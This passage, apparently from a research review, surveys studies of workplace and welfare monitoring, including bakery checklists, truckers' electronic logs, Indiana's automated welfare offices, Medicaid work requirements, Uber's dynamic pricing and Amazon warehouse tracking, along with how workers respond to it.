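Friebel and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed monitoring, at a German bakery chain with 145 shops where staff filled in paper checklists for much of their work. Ordinary workers estimated that they spent about five and a half hours a week on them. In interviews with staff, two of the 22 checklists stood out as slow to complete, of little use and possible to drop. One required workers to sign every day that they had, for example, handled the doughnuts correctly, made eye contact and smiled. The other was a daily log of cash, sold-out items and computer faults. In April 2021, with the works council's agreement, the chain dropped both checklists in a randomly chosen half of its shops, and the experiment ran for ten months.

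Sales rose by 2.7 percent in those shops. Food waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers gave the same scores as before. Sales grew by about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones, and workers reported more trust and commitment, so Friebel and colleagues doubt that the time saved explains the gain. Shop managers, who did much of the form-filling, became much less likely to leave, but workers without vocational training became more likely to. The researchers suggest that these workers may benefit from the structure of checklists.

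Before the experiment, the researchers asked the 15 regional managers to predict which of their shops would do better without the checklists. Sales rose by 5 percent in the shops they picked and did not change in the others. The managers knew which shops had few problems for a checklist to catch and which had staff who resented the forms. Afterwards the company dropped the list about smiling from all its shops and brought back the daily log, which some workers had found useful. Head office had seldom read either form, so the chain lost very little information by dropping them. An employer that switched off a scanner feeding live data to managers might lose more.

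Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, show that control can reduce effort even when it is easy to evade. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, to extract details from photographs of lacrosse matches, paying a flat dollar for 20 pictures. Workers could mark a picture as unreadable and skip it, and the first batch had no checks. For the second batch, a randomly chosen group learned that a computer would count skipped pictures and that anyone who skipped more than eight would receive nothing.

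The limit was generous, because only two pictures in each batch were truly unreadable. It also did almost nothing to stop cheating, since workers could declare every picture readable and type in nonsense. Herz and Zihlmann designed it that way to isolate people's reaction to being controlled. Workers under the limit got 5.5 percent fewer pictures right than they would have otherwise. The drop was 20.5 percent for the hardest third of the pictures, and there was no drop for the easiest. People who had worked carefully on the first batch, when nobody was checking, did 8.7 percent worse, while the others did no worse.

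If difficult work is also the most valuable, averages like these understate how much an employer loses by controlling workers. Herz and Zihlmann cite an experiment in which monitoring improved the part of a job that the employer measured and worsened the rest. The same could happen to a warehouse packer whose scanner records how many boxes she packs per hour but not how carefully she packs them. But a packer who responds to control by putting in less effort risks her job, not just a dollar like the Mechanical Turk workers.

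Explaining the monitoring also matters. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, sorted online workers by past productivity, then randomised whether they were under digital surveillance and whether they heard a justification based on that productivity. Surveillance made no significant difference to output on average. Workers produced less when they heard no justification, whether they were under surveillance or had it removed. This fits Ravid and colleagues' finding that workers have better attitudes to more transparent monitoring.

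### A way to complain

Hirschman thought that people with a voice leave less often. Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2021), in *Sotto Voce*, tested this in two garment factories near Delhi with 7,046 workers, most of them women, paid close to the minimum wage. The company had introduced a service that let workers text the personnel department without giving their names. The dashboard hid the phone number but displayed the sender's sex, department, factory floor and earlier messages. Everyone could use the service, but a randomly chosen half attended a 45-minute training session about it and then received ten reminders over the following months.

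Only 5 percent of the trained workers reported ever sending a message, compared with almost none of the others. The messages concerned pension accounts, missing pay, canteen food and heat on the factory floor. Eight reported sexual harassment, and several named the same person, which led to an investigation. Quit rates among the trained workers were 6 to 10 percent lower, depending on the method of calculation. About 16 percent of the untrained workers quit during the eight months, so this is a difference of one or two workers in every hundred. The evidence for this difference is weak by the usual statistical standards, but the evidence that absence fell by about 5 percent is stronger. Productivity, pay and promotions did not change.

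Adhvaryu and colleagues think that workers valued knowing they could complain, even if they never did, which would explain how a service that few people used could affect so many. Their survey gives this explanation little support, since trained workers were no happier with their jobs and did not rate the personnel department as more responsive. The training itself may have mattered, as a sign that the company was paying attention. Because untrained workers could also use the service, the experiment measures the effect of teaching people about a complaints channel more than the effect of having one.

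The scheme was worth it for the company either way. It cost about $16,500 and saved roughly $25,000, including about $15,000 from not having to replace workers. As in the car plant, the employer benefited from treating workers better largely because they could leave.

### Biometric checks on food rations

In the Indian state of Jharkhand, by contrast, the people being checked had nowhere else to get what they needed. Poor households there buy heavily discounted grain from designated ration shops. Some of the grain that the government pays for never reaches them, which economists call leakage, and shopkeepers can sell the grain they withhold on the open market. To stop this, the state put devices in the shops that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. Households had to pass the check to buy discounted grain.

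*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an experiment covering about 15 million people, in which the state introduced the devices in randomly chosen areas first. The checks alone did not reduce leakage, because a fingerprint identifies the person collecting the grain but does not show how much the shopkeeper hands over. Collecting rations took the average household slightly more time and money. Households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card wrongly lost 10 percent of their benefits, although other people committed most of the theft that the system was meant to catch.

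Later, the government began to use the devices' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and sent it less. Leakage then fell by a large amount, so the monitoring eventually saved public money, but households also received significantly less grain. The state did not introduce this second step at random, so the researchers can link it to both changes only by their timing.

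A worker who disliked the extra visits at the Chinese car plant could quit, and replacing her cost the firm 2,193 yuan. A family in Jharkhand that a ration shop turned away could only buy grain at the full market price or go without. Turning the family away cost the state nothing and even saved some grain. The harm was therefore food that families did not receive, which nobody would have counted if researchers had not asked households. Administrative data alone could have made these losses look like savings, a problem that also arose when Indiana automated its welfare offices.

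### When quitting is the measured response

In most of the workplace experiments, participants could leave, and their leaving is one of the main results. This makes the experiments limited evidence about people who cannot leave. A resignation shows that monitoring made the job worse than the worker's next best option, but it is little guide to colleagues who disliked the monitoring more and had nowhere to go. Their dislike would have to show up in some other way, perhaps as strain, lower effort on whatever the employer does not measure, or silence.

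Quitting also distorts the other measurements. At the car plant, the measured effect of the extra visits on job satisfaction was negative but too small to distinguish from chance. Many of the unhappiest workers had probably left before the survey. The researchers tried to reach some of the leavers through a messaging app, and 65 percent of those replied. If workers could not leave, the unhappy ones would still be there to answer, so the same monitoring could have a larger measured effect on satisfaction even if it bothered people the same amount.

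A different problem with the online experiments is that participants had only about a dollar at stake and could easily switch to another task, so they had little to lose by acting on their resentment of a rule. Herz and Zihlmann's careful workers withdrew effort they had been giving for free. Someone who would lose her home or visa along with her job might instead work harder under the same control, as the model with a fixed wage predicts, and her output would then make the monitoring look successful.

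To settle the matter, researchers could randomise people's alternatives as well as the monitoring, for instance by promising some workers at a monitored site several months' pay if they resign. They could then compare these workers' effort, health and complaints with those of colleagues without that promise. The bonus at the car plant came closest to this, but it changed the value of staying, and the repayment rule gave workers who received it more to lose by leaving. None of the experiments described here gave monitored workers better alternatives to their jobs.

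## Before-and-after studies where monitoring was imposed

Governments and companies rarely choose at random whom to monitor. When they impose monitoring on one group, researchers can compare how that group changes with how a similar, unaffected group changes. If crashes rise by 10 percent among truckers with a new device and by 4 percent among truckers who already had one, the estimated effect of the device is an increase of about 6 percent. The comparison removes influences that both groups share, such as bad weather, but not those that affect only one group. Monitoring also tends to come with a new rule or target, and the study then measures their combined effect.

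### Truck drivers' hours

US federal rules limit how long truckers can drive in a shift, generally to 11 hours. Many drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017 most of them needed an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. The limit on hours stayed the same, so the change tested the effect of monitoring almost in isolation. The government expected fewer tired drivers and forecast in 2015 that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

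Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested that expectation by comparing small trucking firms with large ones, most of which already used such devices. They used data from about four million roadside inspections. Drivers obeyed the limit much more often after the mandate. The most serious violations fell by about 36 percent at first and by more than half once inspectors enforced the mandate strictly, according to EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019).

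Crashes did not fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose 11.6 percent for independent drivers who own their trucks and 9 percent for firms with 2 to 20 trucks. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, at firms of every size, with larger increases at small and medium-sized firms that were new to the devices.

Many truckers are paid by the mile. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, and wrote down 11 hours, now has to average more than 65 to cover that distance legally. Scott and colleagues compare this speeding with what criminologists call displacement, when offenders switch to a different offence because the police have made the first one harder. A driver on an hourly wage would have had less reason to speed, so the device's effect depended on how drivers were paid.

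The comparison with large firms accounts for anything that affected all truckers, but small firms may have changed in other ways that year. Freight demand was strong in 2018, so small firms may have taken on more work or hired less experienced drivers. Some drivers who hated the devices may also have quit, which would change who was left on the road.

A trucker cannot avoid the device by changing employers, because the mandate covers most of the industry. The mandate has also made it easier for employers to watch drivers for their own purposes. According to the LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes*, companies that had to buy the devices got other monitoring features bundled with them, and the mandate became "the backbone for corporate surveillance".

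### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, set out to reduce fraud, errors and costs in the state's welfare system. The state hired IBM to process applications and renewals online and by phone under a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. Until then, a local caseworker had followed each family's case and helped with its forms. Under the new system, applicants spoke to a different operator each time they called, and one missing document could lead to a denial. By early 2009, about 283,000 documents had gone missing. In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman with terminal cancer who lost her benefits because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital, although she had called to explain.

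The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted it. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared those counties with the others, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which had never switched and were unlike the rest. In the 18 years before the change, the number of people on food aid had risen and fallen almost in parallel in the two groups.

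| Programme | How often recipients renew | Fall in enrolment after one year | Fall remaining four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families with children | Every 6 months, and report all income changes | 24% | None |
| Food aid | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3% (could be chance) |
| Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

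Enrolment fell more in programmes where people had to prove their eligibility more often. Families on cash aid are also poorer on average than those on Medicaid, which might have explained the pattern, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who were on all three programmes when the system arrived. Over the next three years, cash aid enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 percent, food aid by 4.2 percent and Medicaid by almost nothing. Because these were the same people, the gap came from the programmes' procedures.

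People who dropped off food aid in the automated counties had incomes about 8 percent lower than those who dropped off elsewhere, and were more often disabled. New recipients, by contrast, were poorer in the automated counties than elsewhere, which suggests that the system put off applicants who needed the money less. Wu and Meyer's explanation is that many applicants need help only briefly and give up if applying is a nuisance, while people renewing their benefits include more of those who depend on them and find forms hard.

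Indiana's overpayment rate for food aid fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national rate, so the system probably removed some people who did not qualify, which was one of its aims. However, auditors calculated the rate from families still receiving food aid, so it left out those who had lost their benefits by mistake.

Several checks support the conclusion that the automation caused the losses. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed. Other ways of calculating the effect gave similar results. The study cannot separate the effects of stricter document checks from those of lost caseworkers and jammed phone lines, so a better-run online system might do less harm. The evidence on people's alternatives is mixed. Counties with more poverty lost more recipients, but counties with more unemployment lost fewer, perhaps because people without jobs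 have fewer earnings to document.

### Arkansas's work reports

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to make people report work to keep Medicaid. The rule required adults aged 30 to 49 to work 80 hours a month, do something equivalent such as job training, or qualify for an exemption. Officials first checked existing records and excused about two thirds of people from reporting. The rest had to report online every month, and they lost their coverage if they went three months in a year without a satisfactory report. By December the state had removed nearly 17,000 people. A federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019.

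Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed 5,955 adults on low incomes by phone, about half in 2016 and half in late 2018. They compared the change among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with the change among younger and older Arkansans, who did not yet face the work requirement. They then subtracted the same difference for Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. This removes the effects of anything that affected all ages in Arkansas, such as new charges introduced with the requirement, or people in their thirties and forties in all four states.

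The share of the target group with Medicaid or similar subsidised insurance fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the others, and the share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.5 to 13.6, so the direction is clearer than the size. Employment changed by −1.1 points, with an interval from −8.7 to 6.5. That interval includes a useful gain in jobs, but the rule could do little to raise employment because nearly 97 percent of the target group already met it or should have been exempt.

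These figures also give a rough upper limit on the system's precision. Sommers and colleagues estimate that about 140,000 low-income Arkansans were in the age group. In 2018, 3.9 percent of those surveyed neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exemption, which would be about 5,500 people in the whole group. Even if the state had removed all of them, more than two thirds of the 17,000 people it removed would have been entitled to stay. The calculation relies on self-reported work, which some people may have exaggerated.

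A third of the target group with Medicaid or similar coverage had heard nothing about the rule, and 44 percent of those it might affect were unsure whether it applied to them. Only about half of the people the state had told to report did so regularly. Twenty-two people said they did not report because they thought they did not meet the work rule, but the survey showed that all 22 did. Others had no internet access. As in the Jharkhand ration experiment, people lost something they were entitled to because they did not get through a check. Since nearly everyone already met the work rule, the reporting requirement probably caused most of the losses.

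In *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, Sommers, Chen and colleagues report a follow-up survey from late 2019, after the judge had stopped the programme. Most of the lost coverage had returned, and employment had still not risen. Among people aged 30 to 49 who had lost coverage in the previous year, 64 percent had delayed taking medicine because of the cost, and half had serious problems paying medical debt. Both problems were more common in this group than among people who had kept their coverage. Some of the group would have lost coverage without the rule, so these figures show the hardship of people without Medicaid more than the effect of the reporting. About 15 percent of the people contacted answered the surveys.

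### The national rule

A 2025 federal law requires most states to introduce a similar rule by January 2027. It applies to the nearly 20 million adults who joined Medicaid when states expanded it to more people on low incomes. Supporters say it will stop people getting benefits they do not deserve, and it should save about $300 billion over ten years. On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration let states postpone removing people until 1 July 2027, and states have until 11 December to decide. Newsday's *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that about a dozen have said they will take the extra time and that Iowa has declined it. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the law.

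States will check people when they apply and when they renew, and renewals will come twice a year instead of once. Indiana's experience suggests that many people could lose coverage because of this change even if they work. The Washington Times (2026) reports that CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, estimates 2.3 million people will lose Medicaid in 2027, while the Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects between 4.9 million and 10.1 million in 2028. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how many people the states can clear from existing data, as Arkansas did for two thirds of its group. The federal government is giving states $200 million to modernise their systems, and technology companies have promised another $600 million in support, according to CMS (2026).

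Nebraska started its Medicaid work rules eight months early. Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that people there are losing coverage mainly because of paperwork. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes one of them, a cancer patient. Some people lose Medicaid every month under any rules, and these reports have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the losses the new rules caused.

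The same law extended work requirements in food aid to more people, including those aged 55 to 64. Newsday reports that enrolment fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulties applying the new requirements. The law also changed other parts of the programme, so the work requirements don't account for all of the national fall.

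### Uber drivers' pay

Uber had long recorded its drivers' trips when, in 2023, it changed how it used the data to set their pay. Until then, UK fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed share, most recently 25 percent. Under "dynamic pricing", which began in London that February, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

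*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 258 Uber drivers, who obtained them under data protection law with help from Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Average inflation-adjusted pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, counting all the time drivers were available for work. Under Uber's definition of working time, which counts only pick-ups and trips, pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Of the 114 drivers whose records cover both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

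Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent, and on some trips it kept more than half. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, which can raise its income without changing its average share. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £50 fare, its average share is 25 percent, but it keeps £21 of the £60, or 35 percent. Binns and colleagues calculate that Uber's income per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. The £8.47 figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, because the records for the following year do not show what passengers paid.

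Before the study came out, press reports said that Uber sometimes kept as much as 47 percent. An Uber spokesman replied that this was not the case when averaged over a week and that the company's share had been stable for many years. The average in the drivers' records is consistent with his statement. Uber's own calculation also leaves out discounts to passengers and charges such as London's congestion fee, which makes its share look smaller.

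To test how predictable pay was, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay from more than 60 details of each trip. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay with a score of 0.84. Trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay with a score of −54, far worse than guessing the average, so what drivers had learned about which jobs paid well was now of little use. Trips from 2023 predicted 2024 pay with a score of 0.89, so the new system followed a pattern that someone could learn from thousands of trips, although a single driver would learn it more slowly.

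The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that companies can use data collected at work to pay people in ways that undermine any chance of a stable income. She calls this "algorithmic gamblification" and compares the company to a casino. Uber's chief executive has told investors that the aim is "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

The drivers' records do not establish whether Uber personalises pay. Drivers who had similar earnings before the change began to earn different amounts after it, and those who kept up their pay tended to accept more of the trips offered. Uber may be rewarding acceptance, as some drivers suspect, or busier drivers may waste less time. The details of each trip explained nearly 90 percent of the variation in pay, but the unexplained part could easily include personal adjustments of a few percent. A better test would compare what Uber offers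 different drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

The study has no comparison group of drivers who kept the old system. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. The 258 drivers are a small share of the roughly 100,000 in the UK, and people who ask a campaign group for help may have had more trouble than most. One driver at a workshop said the drivers had all agreed to the change "because we do not have any other option".

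### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

The same problem is harder to solve in studies of Amazon's warehouses, because scanners, speed targets and discipline operate together. In the December 2024 report that described JC's 37-second task card, Senate committee staff compared injury records that companies must keep under federal safety rules. In 2023, Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries per worker than the industry average. That average includes Amazon, which employs a large share of the industry's workers. In each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in the rest of the industry.

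The comparison cannot show that the pace of work causes the injuries, as warehouse workers often say, because Amazon's warehouses may also differ in their robots, the goods they handle, how many new workers they have and how carefully managers record injuries.

According to the report, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed speed targets during the pandemic. An internal team working on a 2020 project called Soteria linked the pause to fewer injuries and recommended making it permanent, but Amazon's leaders refused. Workers still used scanners during the pause, so this evidence comes closer than the industry comparison to separating the effects of monitoring from those of the penalties attached to it. But the pandemic also changed much else in the warehouses, including staffing and the mix of orders.

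Amazon replied that the Soteria analysis was flawed and that its own later review had rejected the findings. It also said that since 2019 its rate of recordable injuries in the United States had fallen by 28 percent, and its rate of injuries that kept people off work by 75 percent. Amazon's injury rate could fall that much and still be higher than its competitors'. To learn whether discipline for speed causes injuries, researchers would need records for people doing the same job at the same time, with and without the threat of discipline.

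## Surveys and interviews with monitored people

The studies so far each cover one company, one occupation or one public programme. National surveys can estimate how common monitoring is and which workers face more of it. Interviews reach far fewer people but can show how people respond to monitoring. Both methods depend on what people know and are willing to report.

### How common monitoring is at work

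The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked whether their firms used software for any of 15 purposes. Four involved giving instructions, such as setting schedules; seven involved monitoring, such as tracking work speed, location or the tone of phone calls; and four involved evaluation, such as ranking workers on a leaderboard. Ninety percent of American firms used software for at least one of these purposes, compared with 79 percent of firms in the four European countries and 40 percent of Japanese firms. More than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which counts a firm that only schedules shifts by computer.

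*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest survey of workers about monitoring in their own jobs, which the European Commission's research service ran between October 2024 and January 2025. Interviewers called random mobile numbers and spoke to 70,316 people of working age in all 27 EU countries. They asked whether the employer used digital tools to monitor hours, computer use, calls and emails, internet use and movements, among other things. The use of cameras varied most between countries. Half of Romanian workers said their employer used them to watch what workers did, compared with 5 percent of German workers.

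*Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) reports a July 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers from an online panel. One question asked how regularly their organisation would "track your productivity electronically, such as tracking how fast you work". Other questions covered cameras, location and the use of computers and phones. In early 2025, the American Job Quality Survey asked 18,429 adults how often their employer used technology to monitor their performance. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) compares the Job Quality Survey's results with his own.

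| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers, United States | Firm uses monitoring software | 90% |
| OECD | Managers, four European countries | Firm uses monitoring software | 67% |
| OECD | Managers, Japan | Firm uses monitoring software | 32% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Workers, EU | Employer digitally records working hours | 37% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Workers, EU | Employer watches activities by camera | 14% |
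| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Workers, EU | Employer monitors computer use, such as keystrokes | 11% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Workers, United States | Any electronic monitoring, at least some of the time | 68.5% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Workers, United States | Tracking of productivity, at least some of the time | 37% |
| American Job Quality Survey | Workers, United States | Monitoring of performance, at least "a little" | 42% |

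Managers report more monitoring than workers do, but the two sets of figures measure different things. A firm that monitors only its drivers can count as a user, while its office staff truthfully answer that nobody tracks them. Workers also may not know whether they are monitored. In the American Job Quality Survey, 17 percent were unsure whether their employer monitored their performance. If all of them were monitored, the share would be 59 percent instead of 42. In the European survey, only about half of respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring. Researchers would have to question managers and workers in the same firms to find out who is right, and none of these surveys did.

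### Which workers face more monitoring

In the American survey, workers reported similar amounts of monitoring regardless of education or pay. In Europe, monitoring varied by job, with machine operators and drivers reporting 1.8 kinds on average and managers 1.4. People in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, reported the fewest, about 1.1. These jobs are among the worst paid, but many involve no computer or scanner that could produce data.

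The relationship between pay and monitoring depends on the kind of monitoring. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues separate physical monitoring, which follows a worker's body or vehicle through cameras, sensors and satellite tracking, from activity monitoring, which records what people do on computers and phones. Activity monitoring is typical of offices, and bank tellers face a lot of it. Physical monitoring is typical of transport and industry. Of the lorry drivers surveyed, 60 percent said that their employer tracked their vehicle, compared with 8 percent of all workers. People under more physical monitoring tended to earn less (a correlation of −0.14) and to work at night (0.15), while activity monitoring had almost no relationship with pay. The correlation between physical monitoring and pay is small, with income accounting for about 2 percent of the differences in physical monitoring between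 workers.

In the 2024 American survey, 82 percent of Black workers, 73 percent of Hispanic workers and 65 percent of white workers reported some monitoring. Software set the schedules of 52 percent of Black workers and 30 percent of white workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes these gaps to the industries and occupations in which people work. Even so, workers who can find only similar jobs would still find it hard to avoid monitoring by leaving.

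Union members were more likely than other workers to report being monitored (85 percent against 64 percent), although their contracts usually protect them from arbitrary dismissal. One reason may be that they tend to work in larger organisations. Monitoring was reported by 88 percent of workers in organisations with at least 1,000 people, compared with 43 percent in those with fewer than ten. Union members may also be better informed, because some contracts require employers to disclose the monitoring tools they use. But close to half of the 1,634 union members Hertel-Fernandez surveyed in early 2025 did not know whether their contract covered monitoring.

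People who find work through online platforms appear to be monitored the most. *Algorithmic control*, from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, draws on almost 4,000 responses from such workers in 15 countries. About 78 percent said a system logged their hours, and 53 percent said it recorded their screens or keystrokes. The figures varied little with education. The questions differ from those in the survey of all EU workers, so the gap between 53 percent here and 11 percent in that survey is only a rough guide.

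None of these surveys asked what would happen to people if they left their jobs. Pay and education are poor measures of people's alternatives, since a well-paid engineer whose visa depends on her employer may have fewer than a cook in a city full of restaurants. So the surveys do not establish that people with the worst alternatives face the most monitoring, and the results for cleaners and labourers suggest the opposite. The surveys do suggest that employers are more likely to track the movements of lower-paid workers, which is harder to escape during a shift than logging of the websites they visit.

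### Speed, anxiety and injury

Workers who reported constant monitoring also reported worse conditions. In the 2024 American survey, 46 percent of those whose employers tracked their productivity "all the time" said they had to work faster than was safe or healthy, compared with 15 percent of those whose employers never did. The constantly monitored group also reported more anxiety at work (53 versus 41 percent) and more injuries in the past year (about 9 versus 4 percent). The gaps in speed and injuries remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for occupation, industry, age, union presence and other differences. The injury figures are the least certain, because only about 90 of the 1,273 people had been hurt.

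Workers' answers differed greatly depending on what they thought the monitoring was for. Among those who strongly agreed that their employer used it for discipline, 57 percent said they worked too fast, against 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Where workers thought the purpose was to protect their safety or help them improve, Hertel-Fernandez found no link with unsafe speed or injuries. The pooled experiments and field studies also found that the reason an employer gave mattered. But the survey relies on workers' judgments of their employers' motives, and someone who has been hurt or has a hostile manager may decide for that reason that the monitoring is meant to punish people.

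The link between monitoring and stress is much weaker in the European results than in the pooled studies, with correlations of 0.04 for physical monitoring and 0.02 for activity monitoring. These averages may hide a small group who fare much worse. About 2 percent of EU workers face every main type of monitoring along with software that directs and evaluates them, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found clearly more stress and less autonomy among them. They found the same among the 7 percent who face physical monitoring and automated instructions, but not among office workers whose software logs and rates their work. They do not claim that the monitoring caused the stress, since jobs in transport and logistics differ from office jobs in many other ways.

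### Getting round the measure

In interviews, many unhappy workers describe staying, saying nothing and finding a way round the system. This is a third choice besides the two in Hirschman's scheme, which are to leave or to complain.

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in 12 American states. One of the researchers also followed three online forums where Amazon workers talk about their jobs for two years. People on the forums said that new pickers, who fetch goods from shelves, are expected to collect just over 200 items an hour, and 420 in busy seasons.

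Workers call their methods "tricks". A picker whose scanner sends him on a route with long walks can log out, wait five minutes for the system to give those orders to somebody else, and log back in to get a better route. One worker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes for a shelf and its items, then scans them all while standing still. Another, with ten copies of the same book to put away, scans one copy and the shelf ten times and then shelves the whole pile, which lowers his average time per item. Others do the small, easy items first to build a high rate before they reach the heavy ones.

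People also use tricks to rest. One interviewee said the system starts to count a worker as off task after two or three minutes without a scan, so friends at neighbouring stations scan an item for each other during toilet breaks. The threshold Amazon described to the Senate committee was 30 minutes logged off. The interviewee may be wrong about the rule, or the company may have changed it, but workers act on the rule as they understand it.

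Some of these tricks improve the work by saving pointless walking. Others only improve the numbers, which makes the data a poor guide to how hard or how well people work. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers also move hours around in the system so that their own departments do not look unproductive. An employer that judged a new scanner by its recorded rates could mistake a popular trick for a gain in productivity.

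The researchers compare the tricks with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described in the 1970s, when he worked in a factory that paid bonuses for beating a quota. Burawoy and his colleagues became absorbed in winning and so worked harder for the company. Cheon and Erickson argue that most warehouse tricks likewise mix resistance with consent, because workers choose to play and end up maintaining the rates that managers want. The comparison holds better for output than for choice, because Burawoy's colleagues played for extra money, while a packer who misses her rate risks discipline or dismissal. Her decision to play is therefore weak evidence that she accepts the rules, as is a signature on a monitoring form.

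Karen Levy, a sociologist who spent years talking to truckers, describes in *Data Driven* (2023) how some drivers without an electronic log put a sticker on the cab saying they had one, because roadside inspectors tended to wave such trucks through. Other drivers tampered with the devices or threatened to quit.

### Asking a manager

Warehouse workers do speak up, but mostly in private and one at a time. When the system wrongly records a worker as idle, because a conveyor stopped or a scanner logged her out, she has to explain the gap to a manager, who can clear the record or issue a warning. One worker's record wrongly showed her on a break for an hour. She told Cheon and Erickson that she was lucky to be on good terms with her managers, and that the same mistake could cause trouble for other people.

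Cheon and Erickson found that managers were the main source of unpredictability for warehouse workers. Managers in these warehouses decide which of a scanner's errors count, so workers depend on their goodwill as well as on the machine, even though a scanner could in principle limit favouritism.

The researchers found little collective action among Amazon warehouse workers. Workers rarely swap advice on the warehouse floor because most stations isolate them and the pace leaves little time to talk, so they learn how the system works mainly from strangers online. The researchers suggest that scoring workers individually encourages them to look for individual solutions, and that Amazon's efforts to prevent unions may also play a part.

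### Working faster

Most workers try to meet a speed target. One picker said that reaching 99.6 percent of the rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. Interviewees also said they worked faster after a break because time in the break room lowered their rate for the day.

Targets based on other workers' speed add to the pressure. A worker quoted in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of Reddit posts, describes employers who compare each person with the average and discipline the slowest. People then cut corners on quality and safety to improve their times, which raises the average that everybody has to match. Suppose that a group of packers averages 80 boxes an hour and a manager warns anyone below 80. If the slower ones speed up to 80 and the others keep their pace, the average rises above 80 and the slower ones are behind again.

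These accounts fit the model in which an employer who pays a fixed wage uses monitoring to get more effort from workers. They are not evidence for or against the model's prediction that people with less to fall back on give up more, because neither study compares workers with different alternatives.

### Hiding and avoiding services

Some people respond to monitoring by limiting what it can record. Warehouse workers hide in toilets or sit on cases of water where a manager won't see them. One interviewee had friends who were fired for sitting in the break room while clocked in.

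In home care, the people receiving help may change their behaviour too. A 2016 federal law requires electronic checks on home visits that Medicaid pays for, to stop agencies and workers billing for visits that never happened. Many care workers now use a phone app that records where and when each visit starts and ends. Alexandra Mateescu of the research institute Data & Society interviewed care workers and clients for *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021). Some clients had begun to stay at home or plan their outings around the app, because a visit that started or ended somewhere else could look like fraud. Workers corrected the app's mistakes in their own time and sometimes waited for their pay.

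Benefit claimants have more to lose by being open. *Overseers of the Poor* (2001), by the political scientist John Gilliom, draws on interviews with mothers on welfare in Appalachian Ohio, where the state used a computer system to check their claims. The women talked about what their children needed and seldom about a right to privacy. Many hid small earnings or help from relatives that the agency would have deducted. An agency would call this fraud, and in law it often is. Stricter checks therefore catch some people who broke a rule to buy shoes or food, as well as the organised thieves whom officials usually describe.

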